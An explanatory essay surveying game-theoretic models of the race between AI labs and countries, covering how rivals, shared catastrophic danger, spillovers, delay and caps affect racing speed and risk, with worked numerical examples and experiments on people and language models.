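Gan's labs also can't choose how much compute to put into safety. Gan fixes the share at 5 percent because serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff in the model, so a lab that was free to choose would move its customers' compute into safety research. When Gan raises the required share to 25 percent, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4 percent.

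Better safety research produces a similar response. If labs learned 25 percent more from each month of it and kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because the work is safer, labs increase capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

The labs in Gan's model also cannot react to one another. Each commits to a research share for the whole takeoff, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and restraint can last without an outside rule. Gan's race may therefore be faster than one between labs that can watch each other.

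The 69-month takeoff isn't a recommendation for society either, because the calculation leaves out customers' gains and the losses outside the labs. It also requires labs to cut research to 0.06 percent of their compute, which almost stops it at first. They still finish because compute keeps doubling, and by the end 0.06 percent is over three times as much compute as 50 percent was at the start. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

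### Does another racer make it worse?

Gan's formula multiplies by N, which suggests that a race with more competitors is more dangerous. That idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the paper that began this line of work. In its model, n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, means the same as in the race between two hostile states, and runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

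Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the team gains εes/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two are equal when s is μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then

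1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is larger than en. Adding a team doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners. It lowers the cost, because the team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

The formula gives the 20 percent disaster risk in the two-state example when μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. A third rival would raise the risk to 47 percent, and a fourth would raise it to 60 percent. Without enmity there would again be no danger, so enmity starts the race and additional rivals make it worse.

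Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams make the race safer. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Gan's model, which has no such exception in its main version, gives these results for different numbers of labs:

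| Labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a second lab increases the danger most. Adding labs beyond the fourth doesn't change it, because by then labs have no compute left to move into research.

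All of this increase comes from how the labs behave, because in Gan's main version an extra lab adds no danger of its own. In the version where an extra lab does add danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is largest with three labs, and each lab may slow down a little when a fourth joins. The total danger still rose with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tried.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a different answer. In its model, each player decides how many restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but the danger is weakest-link, meaning it depends only on the least restricted version. A single developer would be fairly careful, two developers are the worst case, and adding more competitors beyond two reduces recklessness.

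With more competitors, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The benefit of loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. The harm to a player from loosening them shrinks less, because the player fears the catastrophe itself as well as the loss of a possible prize. By Polborn's formula, two players are the worst case as long as they value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe.

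The models differ on how much danger each lab adds. In Gan's model, the contest reward for arriving a month sooner hardly changes with the number of labs: 2.25 percent with two, 2.5 with three and 2.4 with four. The hurdle rises mainly because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than all the others is responsible for all of the added danger, regardless of how many others there are. So another lab is more worrying if the main fear is many separate accidents than if it is one threat that gets in wherever safeguards are weakest. Even in the second case, a newcomer more reckless than anyone already in the race could make things worse, since Polborn finds that the player who most wants to win determines how reckless everyone can be.

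*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model from Polborn's earlier work. In the new model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The industry's total resources are fixed, so adding firms spreads the same chips and researchers across more companies. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

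In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own compute, so the result is about a newcomer joining the race. The change that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe is closer to breaking up an existing competitor. Both changes make the race more dangerous in these models, and together they support the claim better than either result alone. This also poses a problem for competition policy, which usually treats more competitors as an improvement.

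Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Giving each firm more resources has opposite effects on the danger above and below this level, which matters for limits on compute. In an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article suggests that this is why some AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it.

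Suppose, using invented figures, that a safe win is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe is worth −150, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, arriving first is worth 70 − 45, or 25 on average. If a more crowded race raises the chance to 50 percent, arriving first is worth 50 − 75, or −25, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out and leaves an equally careless rival to win can expect −75, which is 50 worse than arriving first, so it keeps racing.

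## Does a greater shared danger make the racers stop?

In some models of the AI race, under certain conditions, racers stop once a catastrophe that would ruin them all becomes likely enough or bad enough. In another model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect anyone's decision, and a worse one only widens the range of cases in which racers go ahead at a loss.

### How likely is likely enough?

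An August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how great the danger must be to make the racers stop. Two sides, which could be labs or countries, each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If a side wins the race and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the loser gets −W. But there is a chance p that the winner loses control, and then both sides get −D. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

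A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is more than 0 only if p is below

W/(W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold, because each side does better by building whatever the other does. Above it, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, which makes the race an assurance game.

The switch comes at a 10 percent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

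With W at 10 and D at 90, the payoffs are:

| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | 5; the other gets −14 | −10; the other gets −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 each | −18 each |

At 5 percent, a side gains by building whether or not its rival does. At 20 percent, a side that builds alone gets −10, compared with 0 if neither builds. But a side that expects its rival to build still does better by building too, because it gets −18 instead of −26.

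Ash's main worry was that a rival might build in secret and win. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad that would be, because it compares building alone with mutual restraint, and a side doesn't lose the race in either case. But the worse losing is, the more a side has to trust its rival before holding back. At a 20 percent chance of doom, holding back leaves a side 10 better off if the rival does the same and 8 worse off if the rival builds, so it has to be at least 44 percent sure that the rival will hold back. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, it would have to be 62 percent sure. Just above the threshold, at an 11 percent chance of doom, it would have to be 90 percent sure even with losing at −10. So an agreement becomes possible once the danger passes the threshold, and easier to reach as the danger grows further.

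According to the post, leading AI executives are already worried enough to stop racing, since Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Whether that is enough depends on how much they value winning. One reader replied that superintelligence could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. A 10 percent chance of doom outweighs a 90 percent chance of winning only if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and a leader who agrees with that reader may not think it is.

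The calculation also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. As with RAND's model of two countries, the result changes if each side that builds adds its own danger. If each had a separate 20 percent chance of causing doom, the expected payoff would be about −32 for joining a rival's race and −26 for staying out. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the race would be an assurance game only if each side's chance of causing doom were between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, the danger alone would stop both sides. The post's author accepts this point in a reply to another reader. So trust matters most if the danger comes mainly from whoever is in front.

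### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the LessWrong game each side chooses once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can keep changing speed, from a standstill to full speed. Safety work advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Once the leading firm passes the safety threshold, the limit of what safety work can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The danger either stays constant or grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety work, and it continues after the leader stops, until safety work catches up.

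Each firm's profit depends on its own capability, A, and its rival's, B:

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β. The exponent is the same as

(α − β)A + β(A − B)

The first term is the value of being more capable, and the second is the value of being ahead. So β measures the positional part of the rivalry, and α − β is the value that remains when the firms advance together.

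Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, with time measured in years. At full speed, a firm's profit grows at 40 percent a year if its rival stands still and at 10 percent if its rival races too. Suppose also that safety work moves at half of full speed, and that the danger is the same at any distance beyond the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's results then give three regions:

| Danger beyond the safety threshold | Possible outcomes |
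|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety work as a share of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety work, their profits grow at 5 percent a year, compared with 10 percent if they race. Racing is better for both when the danger costs them less than the extra 5 points. The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, which applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the speed of safety work, it gives up 20 points of growth a year but avoids the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing down alone is worthwhile for the leader when the danger would cost it more than those 20 points.

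The distance between the boundaries is (1 − g)β, or 15 points here. If β were zero, the boundaries would coincide, and the firms could never get stuck racing when both preferred to pace. Making the rivalry more positional can also keep a race going at higher levels of danger. If β rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while joint progress remained worth 0.1, the upper boundary would rise from 20 to 35 percent. But if α stayed at 0.4 and more of it became positional, the upper boundary wouldn't move and the lower one would fall, because the firms would gain less from racing together.

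Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, in which one firm is slightly ahead of its rival and level with the safety threshold. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its current profit. If the leader slows down and the rival catches up but keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the leader gets about 0.370 by their formulas. Slowing down would risk a loss of about 1.5 percent for a chance to gain 7 percent. The leader still races if it is certain that its rival will never slow down.

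Faster safety work favours pacing because a firm gives up less growth by slowing to the speed of that work. If safety work moved at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2 and 8 percent. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the danger grows with distance, because they give more weight to dangers late in a race. But when the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can.

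Danger also does not always stop firms that are already well past the safety threshold. A firm that stopped there would have to wait a long time for safety work to catch up, giving up growth while still exposed to disaster. Past a certain distance, both firms prefer to keep racing. If labs recognise a danger only after they have gone well past what safety work can handle, they may have less reason to stop than if they had recognised it earlier.

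All of this assumes that the firms can see each other's progress, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder. It also assumes that the firms know they are both rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this second assumption. In its model, stopping is permanent, each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and each thinks the rival might be a type that never stops. The paper considers a danger so great that each firm would stop immediately if the other did. Even so, firms with little trust in each other race until disaster, which is then certain. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

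As evidence that labs want to slow down together, Fudenberg and Koh cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better. These answers fit an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in whether a lab would keep to the pause once its rivals had stopped. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In a pure assurance game, the labs would need only confidence in one another, not enforcement.

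### Racing at a loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter racers at all. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise, both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

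follower = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, whatever the size of D.

Suppose V is 20, I is 8 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If D is 90, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −18. Doubling D to 180 lowers these to −28 and −36 respectively. Leading is better by 8 in both cases, even though the leader's expected payoff is negative.

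Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values of V at which a player would rather lead than follow but still expects a loss. With D at 90, the region runs from 10 to 32.5. Doubling D raises the upper end to 55, because AI has to be worth more to make up for a worse catastrophe. The lower end stays at 10, because D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find firms racing at a loss, but in their model it happens when there are too many competitors.

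Danger can speed up a race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at 90, this raises the advantage of leading from 8 to 17, because a win by the rival would be more dangerous. With D at 180, the advantage is 26. Tan calls the increase the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in Amodei's, Musk's and Altman's justifications for taking part in the race. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest. By the same formula, though, a player that thought its rival was more careful would become more willing to let the rival win as D rose.

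Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. A player can be first or second, but it can't choose for neither to deploy. Tan acknowledges this, describing the model as one of a race already under way, unlike RAND's model, in which both countries choose a pace beforehand.

The result changes if we add the missing option, in which neither player deploys and both get 0. In the example with V at 20 and D at 90, a player that deploys alone expects −10, so it would rather wait if its rival waits, but it would still deploy if it expected its rival to. This is an assurance game. If deployment costs nothing, Tan's suicide region covers exactly the cases in which the LessWrong game is an assurance game, which are those where the chance of doom, p, is above W/(W + D). In both models, a player should build if its rival does. In the LessWrong game, joining a rival's race beats staying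 out by (1 − p)W, whatever the size of D, so a larger catastrophe can change a player's decision only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives as long as its rival also waits, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan's condition for a first strike to be worthwhile has the same form as the condition for AI to be valuable enough to deploy without expecting a loss. The difference is that Tan assumes a country can wait safely in the nuclear case but not in the AI case.

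Whether waiting is safe depends partly on whether racers can respond to each other. In Tan's model, deployment is a single irreversible step, and nothing the follower does afterwards matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are also already racing, but they can slow down because each sees what the other does and can respond. Competition between labs has so far looked more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, with repeated public releases and leads that often lasted only weeks. A secret sprint to a system that settled the contest would look more like Tan's.

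Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited disaster, wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But a warning shot could change what racers believe about the danger. In the LessWrong example, raising both sides' estimate of doom from 5 to 20 percent would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The two sides would still have to trust each other, and Tan's proposed remedies, liability and prize sharing, are meant for racers who don't.

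### What people and language models do

Experiments offer a rough check on whether danger changes behaviour, using a simplified race from *To regulate or not* (2019). When the final prize matters much more than earnings along the way, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the paper's formulas imply that players are better off if both develop safely once the risk from unsafe development exceeds about 33 percent. But a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to develop safely or unsafely still does better with unsafe development until the risk exceeds about 78 percent.

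Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, which fall below, between and above those thresholds. In each round, a player who chose the safe option earned 1 if the opponent did too and 0.6 if not. A player who chose the unsafe option earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. The player who had moved further by the end won 100, and tied players split it. The winner then faced a chance of losing everything, equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe.

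Suppose players had to choose either safe or unsafe development for a whole race of nine rounds, the expected length. Their average earnings would be:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109; the other gets 5 | 61 each | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 each | 49; the other gets 5 | 27 each | 68% |
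| 90% | 59 each | 12; the other gets 5 | 7 each | 3% |

On these figures, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent should lead people to choose safely much more often, because they would need hardly any trust to do so. In a simulation where players copy successful strategies, they choose unsafely 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. But the human participants made unsafe choices about equally often at both levels. According to the paper's regressions and discussion, they made somewhat more unsafe choices when the maximum was 10 percent, although a figure caption has the opposite result. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, so that comparison wasn't part of their original plan.

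One explanation is that players could switch between safe and unsafe play during the race. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player who was unsafe in one of nine rounds against an always-safe opponent would win the race with only a 10 percent chance of losing the prize. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Because a small lead was enough to win the whole prize, the 90 percent treatment was a weaker deterrent than its maximum risk suggests.

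Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the share of unsafe choices at each risk level, based on ten races per level:

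| Model | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to what the theory predicts. It almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never did when the risk was high. Its average unsafe rate of 33 percent over the first five rounds suggests that it had already switched to safe development when the risk was 60 percent.

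The models' choices are weak evidence about how labs would behave. Several of the models were small, cheap versions. The choices also depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues checked understanding of the game on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore make plausible choices without having worked out how the danger affects its expected payoffs.

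Neither experiment included a shared hazard. In the two-player game, the loser kept the earnings from each round whatever happened to the winner, so holding back protected a player even if the opponent raced. It would not protect anyone in a catastrophe that hit everyone. Danger should therefore have deterred people more than in Tan's model, but they still responded to it only weakly. They might respond more strongly if their own recklessness could ruin someone else. Researchers could test this with a version of the game in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings.

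## Could a fast race be good for society?

A race that is too fast for the labs' own good could still be too slow for everyone else, because customers gain from getting better AI sooner. Models of the race mostly count the labs' own gains and losses, and Gan's leaves out this benefit to customers. Similarly, rivals in ordinary research waste money trying to beat one another but also produce knowledge and cheaper products that they can't fully charge for.

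### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race in which each firm pays up front for research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm spends too much because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter, because a newcomer considers its own chance of winning, even if the discovery would have come almost as soon without it. The results leave out any benefit to society that the winner can't collect.

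Suppose one lab would take five years on average to make a discovery, two labs would take two and a half years, and so on. Each lab pays $0.8 billion to take part. The discovery is worth $1 billion a year, and the winner gets a four-year patent worth $4 billion.

| Lab added | Discovery comes sooner by | Newcomer's expected prize | Value to society without spillovers | Value to society with spillovers |
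|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 10 months | $1.33bn | $0.83bn | $3.33bn |
| Fourth | 5 months | $1.00bn | $0.42bn | $1.67bn |
| Fifth | 3 months | $0.80bn | $0.25bn | $1.00bn |
| Sixth | 2 months | $0.67bn | $0.17bn | $0.67bn |

If only the labs benefit, three labs are best for society, because a fourth costs more than it adds. But the fourth enters anyway, and so does a fifth, which breaks even. Now suppose customers and imitators gain another $3 billion a year in spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. The fifth lab is now worth more than it costs and a sixth isn't, so five is the right number. If the spillovers were much larger, too few labs would enter.

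### How large the spillovers are

In ordinary research, knowledge spillovers seem to far outweigh business stealing. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen studied both effects using data on American firms up to 2015. They found that an extra dollar of research returned about four times as much to society as to the firm that spent it, up from three times in earlier work.

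*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the return on research for the whole economy, where gains one firm makes at another's expense cancel out. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of GDP on research, and income per person grows about 1.8 percent a year. If research causes that growth, a year of research makes the country permanently 1.8 percent richer. At a 5 percent discount rate, that gain is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's GDP, which is about 13 times the cost. Slow adoption and growth from other sources lower the estimate, while better health and benefits abroad raise it. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, summarises the range of returns as $4 to $20 for each dollar spent.

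These are averages over all research, so they are weak evidence about the next dollar spent on frontier AI. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition draws too many resources into the most rewarding research areas and that good problems get solved too soon. A country could therefore do too little research overall and still put too much of it into AI. The researchers whom AI labs hire away from other fields would also have produced spillovers in those fields.

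### Is there a tragedy to correct?

In a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, argued that the race isn't a tragedy of the commons. A factory can dump its waste on other people, but an AI that destroyed the world would also kill its builders. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier cures, would be widely shared too. On this view, each lab already weighs much the same gains and losses as society does, and labs choose different speeds because they disagree about the facts.

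This argument is better than it first looks. In the earlier example, a lab bore $1 trillion of a $100 trillion catastrophe and ignored the other 99 percent. Ignoring that damage would do no harm if the lab also ignored 99 percent of the benefits, because it would still weigh the two in the right proportion. The problem arises if a lab's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the damage.

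A fast race could be good for society if it added little risk, but a lab would probably accept too much. Suppose that getting AI a year sooner is worth $400 billion to society and that the lab gains a quarter of that, in line with the four-to-one ratio of social to private benefit. Suppose also that each percentage point of added risk costs society $1 trillion but costs the lab only $10 billion. Society should then accept at most 0.4 points of extra risk for the earlier date, while the lab would accept up to 10. If there were no danger, the lab would invest too little, because it would ignore three-quarters of the benefit. The lab's gain also includes customers taken from rivals, which is no gain to society.

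Barnett draws support from a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in which the economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Everyone in the model shares the gains and the danger equally, so the size of the population doesn't affect the answer. But the model has one decision-maker and no rivals, so it can't show whether rivals would choose the same speed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones writes of "huge externalities" in the labs' work.

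If the labs' separate and joint interests matched, no lab would want a rule that slowed all of them. Amodei's call for labs to slow down together is evidence that they don't match, though such a call commits a lab to little. Barnett's point about disagreement over facts is stronger, because in Gan's model, labs that think the danger is small enough race just as hard without a prize.

### What a year of delay costs

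About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If AI could prevent those deaths, more people would die the longer it was delayed. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, although at Bostrom's rate it would be about 620 million. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay if it reduced the risk by only one point.

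A break-even calculation puts those two examples on a common scale. Let B be the value per person of getting AI a year sooner, L the value of a life, and p the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts p by more than

(1 − p) × B/L

The factor (1 − p) is there because people enjoy the benefit only if they survive.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so each percentage point of risk costs $100,000 per person. American GDP per person is about $85,000. With 62 million deaths a year among roughly 8 billion people, a year without ordinary deaths would save about 0.8 percent of the population. For a small p, the cuts needed are:

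| What a year's earlier arrival brings | Value per person | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Income 10 percent higher for one year | $8,500 | 0.1 points |
| One extra year of ordinary growth, kept for good | $31,000 | 0.3 points |
| A year without ordinary deaths | $78,000 | 0.8 points |
| Ordinary growth and no deaths | $109,000 | 1.1 points |
| Five years' growth in one, and no deaths | $231,000 | 2.3 points |

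Barnett's two examples fall on the expected sides of the threshold. A 10-point cut for one year is far more than any row of the table requires, while a one-point cut for a decade is only 0.1 points a year.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, so society would want the racing labs' speed only if arriving a month sooner were worth 8.3 percent of $10 million, or $830,000 per person, nearly ten years' income. Even in the scenario with a 25 percent danger, it would have to be worth $170,000 per person. A race that fast could be good for society only if the danger were smaller than Gan assumes, or if delay did less to reduce it.

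In Jones's model, as in this calculation, longer lives matter more than higher incomes. Suppose AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to well-being, society should accept a 35 percent risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists usually assume, the acceptable risk falls to between 2 and 5 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to between 26 and 29 percent.

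### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it immediately raises their average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

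If safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting can be better. These are some of Bostrom's best delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10 percent fall takes a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

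This basic model overstates the harm of waiting. It turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 (2.5 percent) chance of dying each year, about three times the share of people who actually die in a year. Using the actual rate of 0.8 percent in the same formula lengthens the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct delay is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

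If safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Competition makes this plan harder, because a lab with a finished system would have to hold it back while its rivals were catching up.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and works out how much to spend. In the main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

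Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

But the 15.8 percent doesn't fit Jones's own value of life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. This happens because the formula compares the lives saved with one year of lost consumption instead of ten.

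If we count all ten years and keep Jones's other assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing a 1 percent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The case for heavy spending therefore holds if the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is roughly right, but not at the 1 percent Jones chose as a cautious starting point.

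### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about values. If people who might live in the future count morally, extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths, which could justify a very long delay. Barnett replies that an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own, and that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. But the case for caution doesn't depend on future people. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

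How long a delay can be worthwhile depends on the size of the danger, which is a factual question. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, and each year of delay has to cut the risk by 1.1 percentage points, the 12-year delay would have to cut it by about 13. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent and counts only people alive today should reject that plan even if delay removed all the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent could accept the plan if it removed about a quarter of the danger.

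The table may also overstate how much the benefits of AI depend on its arrival date. In a reply to a reader, Barnett points out that medical progress needs factories and supply chains as well as discoveries. A lag between discovery and treatment doesn't by itself reduce the number of lives lost to a delay, because it only changes which year's patients miss out. But if existing AI can find some of the cures, or companies can build the factories during the delay, a year's wait for superintelligence might hold back treatment by only six months, which would halve the number of lives lost.

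The largest disagreement is over how much a year of delay would improve safety. Gan assumes that it would help a great deal. Barnett thinks delay would hardly reduce the danger, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use, as people found faults and fixed them. Learning through use works for failures that people survive. It also doesn't clearly favour a race. A reader called titotal replied to Barnett that gradual change is easier to adapt to. Slower releases would give people more experience with each model before the next one arrived.

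Researchers could test part of this by tracking over time how often safeguards fail in models of similar capability. A pause in capabilities development would help if failures become less common mainly with months of safety research. If they become less common mainly with months of public use, a pause would help only if people kept using the existing models during it.

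## Would a cap or a compute limit work?

A cap improves on the equilibrium in both worked examples. Limiting each fisherman to 2 units of effort raises his earnings from 9 to 12. Limiting each contestant to spending $10 raises what each nets from $10 to $20 and leaves the odds the same. The fishery needs a limit on total effort, whoever supplies it, while the contest needs a limit that binds every rival at once, because a contestant who kept spending $20 would gain at the others' expense.

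### Should racers be able to trade permits?

Suppose a regulator issues six fishing permits, each good for one unit of effort, and gives two to each of three fishermen. With six units in use, each unit earns 12 − 6, or 6. If one fisherman sells a permit to another, the third still earns 12. Trading is useful because it moves the fishing to whoever does it most cheaply. A fisherman who saves 1 per unit on fuel would pay up to 7 for a permit that is worth 6 to its owner. Nobody gains by buying all the permits, since one fisherman with all six would earn 36, the same total the three earn when each holds two.

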